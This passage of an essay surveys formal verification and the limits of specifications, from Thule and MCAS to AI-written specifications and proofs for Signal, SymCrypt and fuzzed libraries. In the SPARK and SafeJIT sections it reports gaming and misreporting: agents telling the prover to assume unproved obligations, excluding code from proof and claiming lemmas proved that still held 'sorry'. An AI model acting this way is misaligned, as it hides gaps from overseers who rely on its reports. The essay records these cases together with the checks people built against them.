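A postcondition that is too strong would be easier to notice. If it required r < b − 1, no program could meet it for 14 and 5, where the remainder is 4, and the proof would fail. A precondition that is too strong is harder to notice, because it leaves fewer inputs to prove anything about. If it rules out every input, every program is correct. Nair and colleagues built such a specification as a control for their tests of AI-written specifications. Its postcondition got perfect scores for accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, while its precondition accepted none of the inputs that the task required. An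 attempted proof therefore gives no warning when a specification requires too little of the program, though it tends to expose one that requires too much.

### Smith and the rising moon

Mathematics settles what division is, so anyone who looks closely can see that r < b is missing. Most software has no such standard to compare its specification with. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, gave an example from nuclear defence in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles because its radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. It took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false, according to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*. The officers had good reasons to doubt the warning, since the system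 was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argued that a proof would not have helped. Designers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model of the part of the world that concerns them, and a proof compares the program with the specification. If the designers assume that only missiles produce such echoes, they will specify an alarm for those echoes, and a program that raises the alarm for the moon meets the specification. Smith wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. He thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to say that such proofs show "correctness", and suggested "relative consistency" instead.

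Smith did not think more careful designers could avoid the problem altogether. Every model leaves things out, since a model that included everything would be useless, but a machine acts in the real world, which includes whatever the model omits. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often fail to detect bicycles. Smith once saw a light turn green for the cross traffic when a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction. Simulations don't reveal such gaps, because the people who write them use the same model. Human operators can notice that something is wrong, as they did at Thule, but nobody can specify their behaviour precisely. Designers therefore have to choose between a system they can prove more about and one in which people can overrule the machine.

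Peter Ladkin, who had also answered Fetzer, thought Smith had claimed too much. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) noted that leaving something out of a description does not make the rest false. If he says his jacket is red, that is true even if he doesn't mention the pockets. For some programs, people can also establish that the requirement itself is right. The specification of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, can state exactly the mathematical function the user wants.

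Ladkin is right about programs of that kind, and his point covers division too. But the jacket is a poor comparison for the radar, because the designers at Thule not only left the moon out of a description but also relied on an inference from echoes to missiles, which is valid only if nothing else in the sky produces such echoes. Ladkin called requirements the "logical weak point" and accepted that it may be impossible to establish precisely whether a missile-warning system's requirements match what its users intend. Requirements about harm or human values are even further from mathematics.

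Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, wrote in a column that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The blogger egdaylight quotes the column alongside Smith's paper.

### MCAS and WPA2

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. MCAS moved the tail surface to push the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor on the outside of the aircraft indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

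On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave readings about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it up again, more than twenty times, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, a false reading started the same sequence on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In both cases MCAS responded to the reading as its designers had intended. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the requirements called for MCAS to use only one. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, but the crews faced several alarms at once. A valid proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes. Boeing fixed the system mainly by changing the requirements, so that the software now compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each event.

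A device that joins a Wi-Fi network secured with the WPA2 standard exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, when most Wi-Fi networks used WPA2, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven found a way to read the traffic despite the proof.

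After the third message, the device installs the key and starts numbering its packets. It encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number, so it must never use the same number twice with the same key. If the device's reply to the third message is lost, or an attacker blocks it, the access point sends that message again. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and restarted the numbering, so they encrypted different packets with the same stream. Combining two such encrypted packets cancels out the stream, and an attacker who knows or can guess the contents of one packet can work out the other.

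None of this contradicts the theorem, because the attacker never learns the key and both sides are who they claim to be. Vanhoef and Piessens explained that the model behind the proof did not cover when a device should install the key. The Stanford group had proved two true properties but left out a third that users needed, whereas Boeing had assumed something false about sensors and pilots. Researchers have since also found wrong assumptions in verified distributed systems.

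### Ways to check a specification

In 2019 Derek Jones argued on a system safety mailing list that proving a program correct amounts to writing two programs and calling one of them the specification. If both contain the same mistake, the proof will still succeed. David Crocker, whose company sells verification tools, replied that a specification should be much shorter and simpler than the program, so it should contain far fewer errors (Crocker 2019, in *Fetzer*). People can also check it against examples of what they expect, and writing it exposes ambiguities in what they asked for.

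Crocker gave no measurements, but the division example supports him. Its one-line specification covers both the slow program and the much faster one that doubles the divisor. The advantage shrinks when the task consists mainly of special cases. For example, the French railway's 3,000 pay rates take up as much room in a specification as in a program.

Writing a specification forces people to decide what they mean. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A programmer or an AI model can write code for one reading without noticing the other. Someone who has to write a postcondition is more likely to notice both, but only the user knows which is right. Lahiri therefore considers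 validating specifications the main bottleneck in making AI-written code reliable.

Another way to check a specification is to work out what follows from it. The division specification should allow exactly one answer for each pair of inputs, and the proof of this in the first section used the condition r < b. If the specification omitted that condition, the proof would fail, and anyone who attempted it would find the omission.

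Machines can do some of the work of checking a specification. In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", yet an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. Lahiri and his colleagues found the flaw with an automated method that alters known correct answers and counts how many of the altered answers the specification rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3, but the specification would also accept 2 alone. Requiring an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists fixed the flaw.

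Users can help clarify what a program should do without reading any logic. A system called TiCoder generates several programs from a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

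All these checks cover only the cases someone tries, which is the weakness Dijkstra saw in testing. A reviewer could have asked the designers at Thule what their system would do when the moon rose, but only if the reviewer had thought of that case.

### Specifications written by AI

If AI models are to write specifications along with programs and proofs, it matters how often the specifications are right. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model reads a problem in ordinary English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. It gets three sample tests, and it may run the verifier and revise its work for up to 75 minutes.

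Hidden tests then check whether the specification accepts and rejects the right inputs and answers. An average problem has 80 valid inputs and 78 right answers to accept, and 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong answers to reject. A single mistake counts as failure. Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs, which makes them harder than tests a model would generate.

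| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score drops 19 points when the tests also check whether its specifications reject what they should. Its specifications often have the same flaw as the weakened division example, so a proof against them would succeed for some wrong programs. The three lowest-scoring models failed largely because their specifications did not compile, so their scores partly measure their ability to write valid Verus code. All six models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and scores have probably risen since.

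A model can solve a problem and still fail to specify it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, and found that it had solved 153 of them in Python. When they had the same model judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, so a model's approval of its own specification is weak evidence that the specification is right.

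Training can greatly improve the specifications a model writes. In Lean, a natural way of stating a postcondition often cannot be run on examples. *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each such postcondition with a version that can be run, which makes specifications easy to test and lets a model be rewarded for passing. After this training, a 27-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen passed on 84.3% of 300 test problems in at least one of four attempts, up from 14.3%. It did better than every frontier model in the comparison.

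Wang and colleagues' pipeline produced specifications and programs for 3,037 problems, all of which passed the tests and a panel of AI judges. They then measured the errors that these checks had missed. When they tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agree, they found mistakes in 31 problems, or about 1%. Experts then read through the 300 test problems and found errors in 21, and proving the programs correct exposed one more. That error rate, about 7%, is low for a first draft but high for a specification that nobody will read again. In nine of the 300, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so the theorem that they agree was true but did not reveal the error, as one would expect from Jones's objection.

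Even assertions inside a program seem to be too weak more often than they have bad syntax. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) had an older coding model insert assertions into correct programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.90 for assertions that could be run, 0.63 for assertions that held when the program was right, and 0.26 for assertions that failed when someone had introduced a bug.

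### What 49,280 proofs missed

Contest problems are short and clearly specified. Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet had AI agents write real security software in SPARK, including encryption routines and an encrypted messaging program. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that the prover confirmed 49,280 proof obligations for about 78,000 lines of code. The human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results. One encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable.

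The verified FrodoKEM code was still wrong. The scheme comes in several sizes, and the agent had written an encoder that always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The proofs succeeded, and the code passed the official test examples for that size. Only the examples for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

Another error was in the code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides compute their keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded, and the opening exchange with another computer worked because it does not use those keys. The first encrypted message failed when Philipp's program talked to OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people had written.

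The encoder's proof is closer to a proof of a very modest specification than to a correct proof of a wrong one, which is how Philipp presents it. For FrodoKEM and SSH, the prover had shown only that the code never overflows, reads outside its data or fails in similar ways, and nobody had stated what the encoder should compute. A full specification might have caught both errors, unless its author misread the standard in the same way as the agent. The agents also wrote most of the specifications in this project, so Philipp considers checking them against the standard the main duty left to people.

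Some requirements do not concern a program's results. SPARK cannot express that an encryption routine's timing must not reveal the key, so Philipp tested this with separate tools.

An agent can also weaken what it has to prove. When an early version could not prove some of its obligations, the agent inserted instructions for the prover to assume them, and then reported success. Philipp forbade this. Later the agent marked many parts of the code as outside the scope of the proof, which has the same effect. Some code legitimately needs that setting, so Philipp couldn't ban it, and a person has to check each use.

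### The Navier-Stokes translation

Mathematicians face a similar problem when someone translates an informal proof into Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether speeds in a smoothly flowing three-dimensional fluid can grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that they can, and another model spent 17 hours putting the result into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof but have learned very little from the 166-page paper OpenAI published.

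Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem but argue that it does not guarantee that the paper it formalizes is right. Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but it does not check the paper. A model that has to produce something Lean will accept can quietly repair a false step or switch to another argument.

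They demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, although the original argument was still wrong.

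Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. In one, the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order m using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean result needs order m + 5. In the other, the Lean code proves a different bound on a term involving pressure, by a different method. They do not say that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof of the theorem works with the extra derivative, but the paper's sharper bound has no formal proof.

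This matters mainly to mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's methods. A mistranslated *statement* is much worse, because the proof then establishes a different claim from the one intended.

Lean's conventions make some such mistakes easy. Its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A careless translation that uses this function sets n to 0, and Lean will then accept proofs about n even though no number fits the text's definition.

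Bastounis and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide for every definition of this general kind whether the number exists, even if the procedure could solve Turing's halting problem. They conclude that faithful automatic translation is harder than any computational problem. Like Rice's theorem, though, the result rules out only a method that works for every text. A translator that refused to continue without a proof that the number exists would avoid this particular mistake.

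Current systems are less reliable. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one of the books as done. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through those statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but other AI systems did most of the checking.

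## How verified software has fared

If the case for proof is right, errors in verified software should turn up in the specification, in the assumptions, or in code that nobody verified, and hardly ever in the part that has a proof. Engineers have built enough verified systems to check this prediction, and it has held up well. But proofs used to take so much work that very few projects had one, so most of the long-term evidence comes from a handful of unusual programs.

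### seL4

The kernel of an operating system is the core that controls the machine's memory and decides which programs may use what. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. seL4 is a very small operating system kernel, with 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof in Isabelle that this code does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof implies, among much else, that seL4 never crashes. The team later proved that seL4 can keep programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission. They also proved that the compiled binary for one type of processor matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. The proofs still assume that the hardware behaves as modelled, and that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly are correct.

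seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* turns this into twenty years, but a team shared the work and finished it in a few. About 11 of the twenty person-years went into the proof itself, as *SafeJIT* (2026) notes, and the rest went into frameworks and tools. The complete development came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years.

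*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. A statement ten times as long would then need a proof a hundred times as long. Changes also took a lot of work, as De Millo and colleagues had warned. When the seL4 team added one feature, reply capabilities, updating the proofs took around a person-year.

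Klein and colleagues reported that people using and testing seL4 had found 16 errors in its code, and that work on the proof then uncovered another 144. Later problems arose from things the proof did not cover. In 2018, for example, the developers had to add a defence against Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors that let programs read the operating system's memory.

The American military research agency DARPA funded a harder trial, in which engineers put seL4 into the Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. In 2015 a team of professional hackers spent six weeks attacking it. They had the source code and control of one part of the helicopter's computer system from the start, but they could not get from there into the parts that flew the helicopter. Earlier in the same programme, hackers had easily taken over an ordinary small drone.

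This is better evidence than six weeks of normal use, because the hackers were free to attack whichever assumption looked weakest. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proof, because the engineers had also divided the software into isolated parts and rewritten some of it in safer languages, and nobody attacked a helicopter with the same design and an unverified kernel for comparison.

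### CompCert against random programs

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and proved correct in Rocq. Their theorem is that if a source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert produces machine code for it, the machine code behaves according to that meaning. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

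In 2011 John Regehr, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and Eric Eide published a study of C compilers using Csmith, a program they had written to generate random C programs whose results the language standard fully determines. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

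CompCert also had bugs at first, but in different places. Some were in the front end, which reads the source text and which the proof did not cover at the time. Another arose because the machine model left out the 16-bit limit on memory offsets in some PowerPC instructions, so CompCert could produce an instruction with an offset that did not fit. All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, which rearrange programs to run faster. Regehr and his colleagues used about six years of processor time looking for such a bug in CompCert and found none.

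That is probably the best piece of evidence for Dijkstra's position, because the same test was run on both verified and unverified programs. CompCert had a slight advantage because it attempts fewer optimisations than its main competitors, which leaves fewer places for bugs. But the competitors had far more users to report their bugs, and still had hundreds left.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

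A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network. Distributed systems are good candidates for proof because they are hard to test: messages can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read the code of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and tested them. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results.

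Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. In Verdi, for instance, a crash while the system was saving a snapshot could lose users' data. Three more bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, which could accept a program they should have rejected. Fonseca's team found no errors in the verified protocols themselves, although such errors are common in unverified systems of this kind. The team then built a tool that tests the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

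Newer systems have had similar trouble. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with random inputs. The tests revealed a buffer overflow, a write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

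Readers can also overestimate how much of a system has a proof. SP1 Hypercube produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025 the company behind it announced a joint effort to verify all the system's core components in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, had to explain that this effort had established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system. Almost forty years earlier, Viper's advertisements had also blurred the distinction between verifying parts of a system and verifying all of it.

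### How much credit the proofs deserve

Sceptics can object that projects like seL4 would have done well without proofs. Their small, expert teams chose well-understood problems and designed the programs to be easy to verify. Nobody has tested this objection by adding proofs to a random half of a group of ordinary software projects and comparing how often the two halves fail.

Work on the seL4 proof uncovered 144 errors, nine times as many as everything before it, even though the team was as careful as any and people had already been using the code. Csmith's results for CompCert also suggest that a proof helps. But we can't tell from either result how much a proof would help an average team with an average program, which may have no clear specification.

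The record also provides little evidence about very rare failures, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave. Far fewer people use CompCert than GCC, a standard unverified compiler, so some faults in CompCert's unverified parts may remain undiscovered because no user has encountered them.

### Signal, down to the compiled program

AI has removed one of the reasons so few programs were verified. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified the core of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The verification took four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), DeepMind's researchers called it the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol.

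Researchers and several AI models first translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. The goals include keeping messages secret, confirming who sent them, and limiting the damage if an attacker temporarily gains access to a phone. Because Signal keeps changing its keys, the attacker should not be able to read messages sent before the break-in or some time after it ends. Agents running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model then wrote the proofs in Lean.

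The proofs are about the compiled program for Arm processors, not the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the specifications and the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million prove that the program's instructions carry out the protocol. The agents marked about one per cent of the codebase for people to check. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the trusted base includes some 26,000 lines that specify the goals and describe the machine. That is 0.4% of the total, but three times the length of seL4.

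The proofs assume that the basic encryption operations work as intended. They do not cover the rest of the app, the phone it runs on, or an attacker who keeps access to the phone. The theorems would still hold if someone distributed a version of Signal that copied each message before encrypting it.

DeepMind found no new flaws in the code it examined, which could mean that the code is good or that the specifications are weak. To find out, the researchers put back two real bugs that Signal had already fixed. Both times, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered program was insecure. This is a sensible check, similar to how Lahiri and his colleagues used altered answers to test specifications. A specification as weak as "a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0" was for division would probably not have exposed the bugs. But the researchers already knew about both bugs, so the check provides less evidence about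 kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost. The project also had a head start from earlier proofs about parts of Signal's code, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*. Most of the team's effort went into the specifications, and their paper concludes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". One of the researchers, Swarat Chaudhuri, does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because that would be like taking an exam it had written itself, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*.

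### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tried to avoid writing specifications. Many open-source projects already have *fuzz harnesses*, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. The two companies turned each harness into a theorem that no data it feeds in can crash the library. In October 2026 they reported proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

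Lim and colleagues describe the method step by step:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor with an openly published design. It adds checks that stop the program whenever it misuses memory or does something the C language leaves undefined.
2. Software generates the theorem from this program and a machine model that covers the processor and Linux. It says that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, whatever the modelled operating system does.
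3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the Rocq kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, the software generates a new theorem, and Claude starts on a new proof.

An agent could cheat at the last step by changing the library so that it does nothing and therefore cannot crash. To discourage this, the companies penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and audited all the changes.

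Claude produced about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, took an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Random testing would rarely try such a case, since testers prefer small inputs that run quickly. Another bug was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its data. Claude also found a flaw in libexpat, which a great many programs use to read XML files.

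Anthropic stresses that the libraries are not free of bugs. The guarantees cover particular properties of single-threaded RISC-V programs running in a model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, without the added checks, and often in multithreaded programs. Where Claude repaired a library, the theorem applies to the repaired version, and users benefit only once the maintainers accept the repair.

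Lim and colleagues have a more basic objection. A fuzz harness usually calls a library's functions once each in a fixed order, so a proof about the harness covers only that sequence of calls. They invented a small library to show the problem. It reads data in chunks and remembers its position. Before each read, it should cap the requested length at the amount of data left, but it mistakenly caps it at the total length. Suppose there are 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 of them twice. The second read starts at position 40 and ends at 80, which is 16 bytes too far. A harness that reads only once never triggers this bug, so a valid proof that the harness never crashes doesn't rule the bug out.

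Lim's team then examined 29 of the libraries and found that the harnesses call, on average, 22% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The figure is 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. The team had AI agents write new harnesses that call the functions in any order the documentation permits, which raised the average to 89%. Testing with these harnesses has already exposed new bugs.

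Nobody has yet proved that the new harnesses never fail, and doing so will be harder because someone, or some model, has to find an invariant that holds after any permitted sequence of calls. For the invented library, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the total length, and the faulty read breaks it. The original project partly avoided finding invariants, the hard part of Hoare's method, by choosing theorems in which they mattered less. Finding hundreds of real bugs is still a good result for specifications that took no effort to write.

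In a different experiment at Anthropic, knowing what to prove seems to have mattered more than the method of checking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs. When the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found eight of them. When the researchers also told it the rule the code was supposed to obey, it found all 21. Ordinary code review by the same model found 20 with the rule and 11 without it. Some of the bugs were old enough that the model may have remembered them from training, but that would have helped with or without the rule and cannot easily explain the difference.

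### What a proof costs now

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) best shows how the work of verification has changed within one project. The team verified 16,700 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, the encryption library in Windows, with 237,000 lines of Lean. The ratio of 14 lines of Lean per line of code is a modest improvement on seL4's 23, but AI agents now write the Lean. At first, one part of one algorithm took the team about six months. By September 2026 an agent could write a formal specification of a whole new algorithm, program it and verify it in about a week, and people then spent a few days reviewing the result. The tools improved along with the agents, so the team declines to say how much of the time saved is due to AI.

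Reviewers can skip nearly all of that Lean code, but they must read the specifications, which the team kept as close as possible to the official standards, ideally line by line. The team also trusts the Rust compiler, the two programs that translate Rust into Lean, and its own transcription of what certain processor instructions do. The proofs do not cover timing leaks, which the team tests for.

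The developers of curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, reported that three people needed five months to verify it. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, then had their system CryptoProver construct a new, independent proof without changing the code that runs. The model might have seen the earlier proof, but they also used the system to verify an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no proof before.

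Small programs have become cheap to verify. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 programs from a benchmark in about 35 hours, for $1,792. The average proof cost $1.35 and the most expensive cost $5.67. Harder problems cost somewhat more.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a prover that solved every problem in two existing benchmarks. On 2,000 new statements about programs, it proved 84% of those about edge cases but only 31% of those that specified a function's full contract. A machine generated the statements, so some that the prover failed to prove may be false.

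Distributed systems remain difficult to verify. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can prove properties of real systems described in the specification language TLA+. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70. One of the systems was etcd, whose servers keep identical logs of every change and elect a leader to coordinate them. Each election begins a new numbered term. The model proved that no term has more than one leader, but failed to prove that entries remain in the log once the servers have committed to them, which is the property users care about most. It proved none of the properties for ZooKeeper, a similar system.

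Cost can also become a problem again when programs are large or change often. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), about AI agents that design data systems, reports that proving a highly optimised design correct is "not that difficult" for a model like GPT-6 Astra but is expensive. When AI verified C libraries in *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), writing the proofs took more than 82% of the machine time.

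Yet machine time is a much smaller obstacle than the years of expert work that seL4 required. *SafeJIT* describes how agents verified, down to the machine code, a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program while it is running. Once the specifications were ready, agents could prove different functions at the same time, and the last batch took three days. One agent reported a lemma as proved although its proof still contained a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. The people in charge guarded against this by checking that proofs contained no "sorry", used only the expected axioms, and left the statement unchanged. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert itself from Rocq to Lean in six weeks.

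### Will proof become ordinary?

In December 2025, before any of these AI results, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that for most programs, bugs had been expected to cost less than proving there were none, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. His "wild guess" was that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. If AI made proofs cheap, he argued, far more software would be worth verifying. AI would also create a need for proofs, because people would rather have a proof than review all the code that models write.

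He was right about the price, and sooner than he seems to have expected, since he spoke of full automation "in the next few years". The case for verification has also grown stronger because AI has made it much cheaper to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so an undiscovered bug now costs its owner more on average.

Kleppmann was a little too confident in the checkers. He thought it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past one, and seven months later Kumar did so with the Collatz conjecture. The specification is a more serious difficulty. Kleppmann foresaw this, and argued that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, so having to write only the specification would still be progress. That is true, but proofs now need almost no work by hand. Someone who wants to verify a program today has to compare the effort of specifying it with the effort of releasing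 it unverified, as most companies do.

Encryption suits proof unusually well because public standards specify exactly what the program should compute. Most software has no such standard. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that several start-ups now hope to verify the world's software, but that software is much messier than mathematics and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Chaudhuri, whose team verified Signal, said there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

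Kleppmann suspected that the last obstacle would be culture, because engineers would be slow to realise that proof had become practical. So far, nearly all the AI-written proofs have come from research groups and AI companies, and few from firms that routinely verify their own products. SymCrypt comes close, since Microsoft ships some of the verified code. Signal's engineers had also begun to work with proofs before DeepMind's project. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the verification company Cryspen, describes proofs about the core of a new part of the protocol. These proofs run automatically whenever someone changes the code, so the engineers find out if a change breaks one before the new version reaches users.

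## What can be proved about learned systems

A *learned system*, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data, not from instructions a programmer wrote. Nobody can say what each part of such a system is for, whereas the engineers who verified seL4 and Signal could do so for their code. Proof still applies in principle, because a trained network is an exact mathematical function. But there is usually no specification to prove it against, and nobody designed its structure with a proof in mind.

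### A function without a specification

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes it through layers of simple units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights* and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. The weights are then fixed, and a typical image classifier is a program made of multiplications, additions and comparisons. It has no loops, so it always ends, and a proof about it needs no loop invariants.

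The first difficulty in proving a learned system correct is writing the postcondition. For a network that detects pedestrians, the postcondition would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which is why engineers train a network instead of writing a program. "Harmless" is even harder to define, because whether an answer does harm depends on what people do with it.

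A proof is also harder to find. The division program had a simple invariant because its designer had one in mind. Training adjusts weights to fit the data, and an individual weight has no purpose that a proof could use. Dijkstra's warning about looking for a proof of a finished program fully applies here.

Researchers have therefore turned to properties they can state. The most common is *local robustness*, which means that no small change to the pixels of one particular image changes the network's answer.

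### A proof about two neurons

Here is a network with two ReLU neurons that takes two sensor readings, x1 and x2:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2
```

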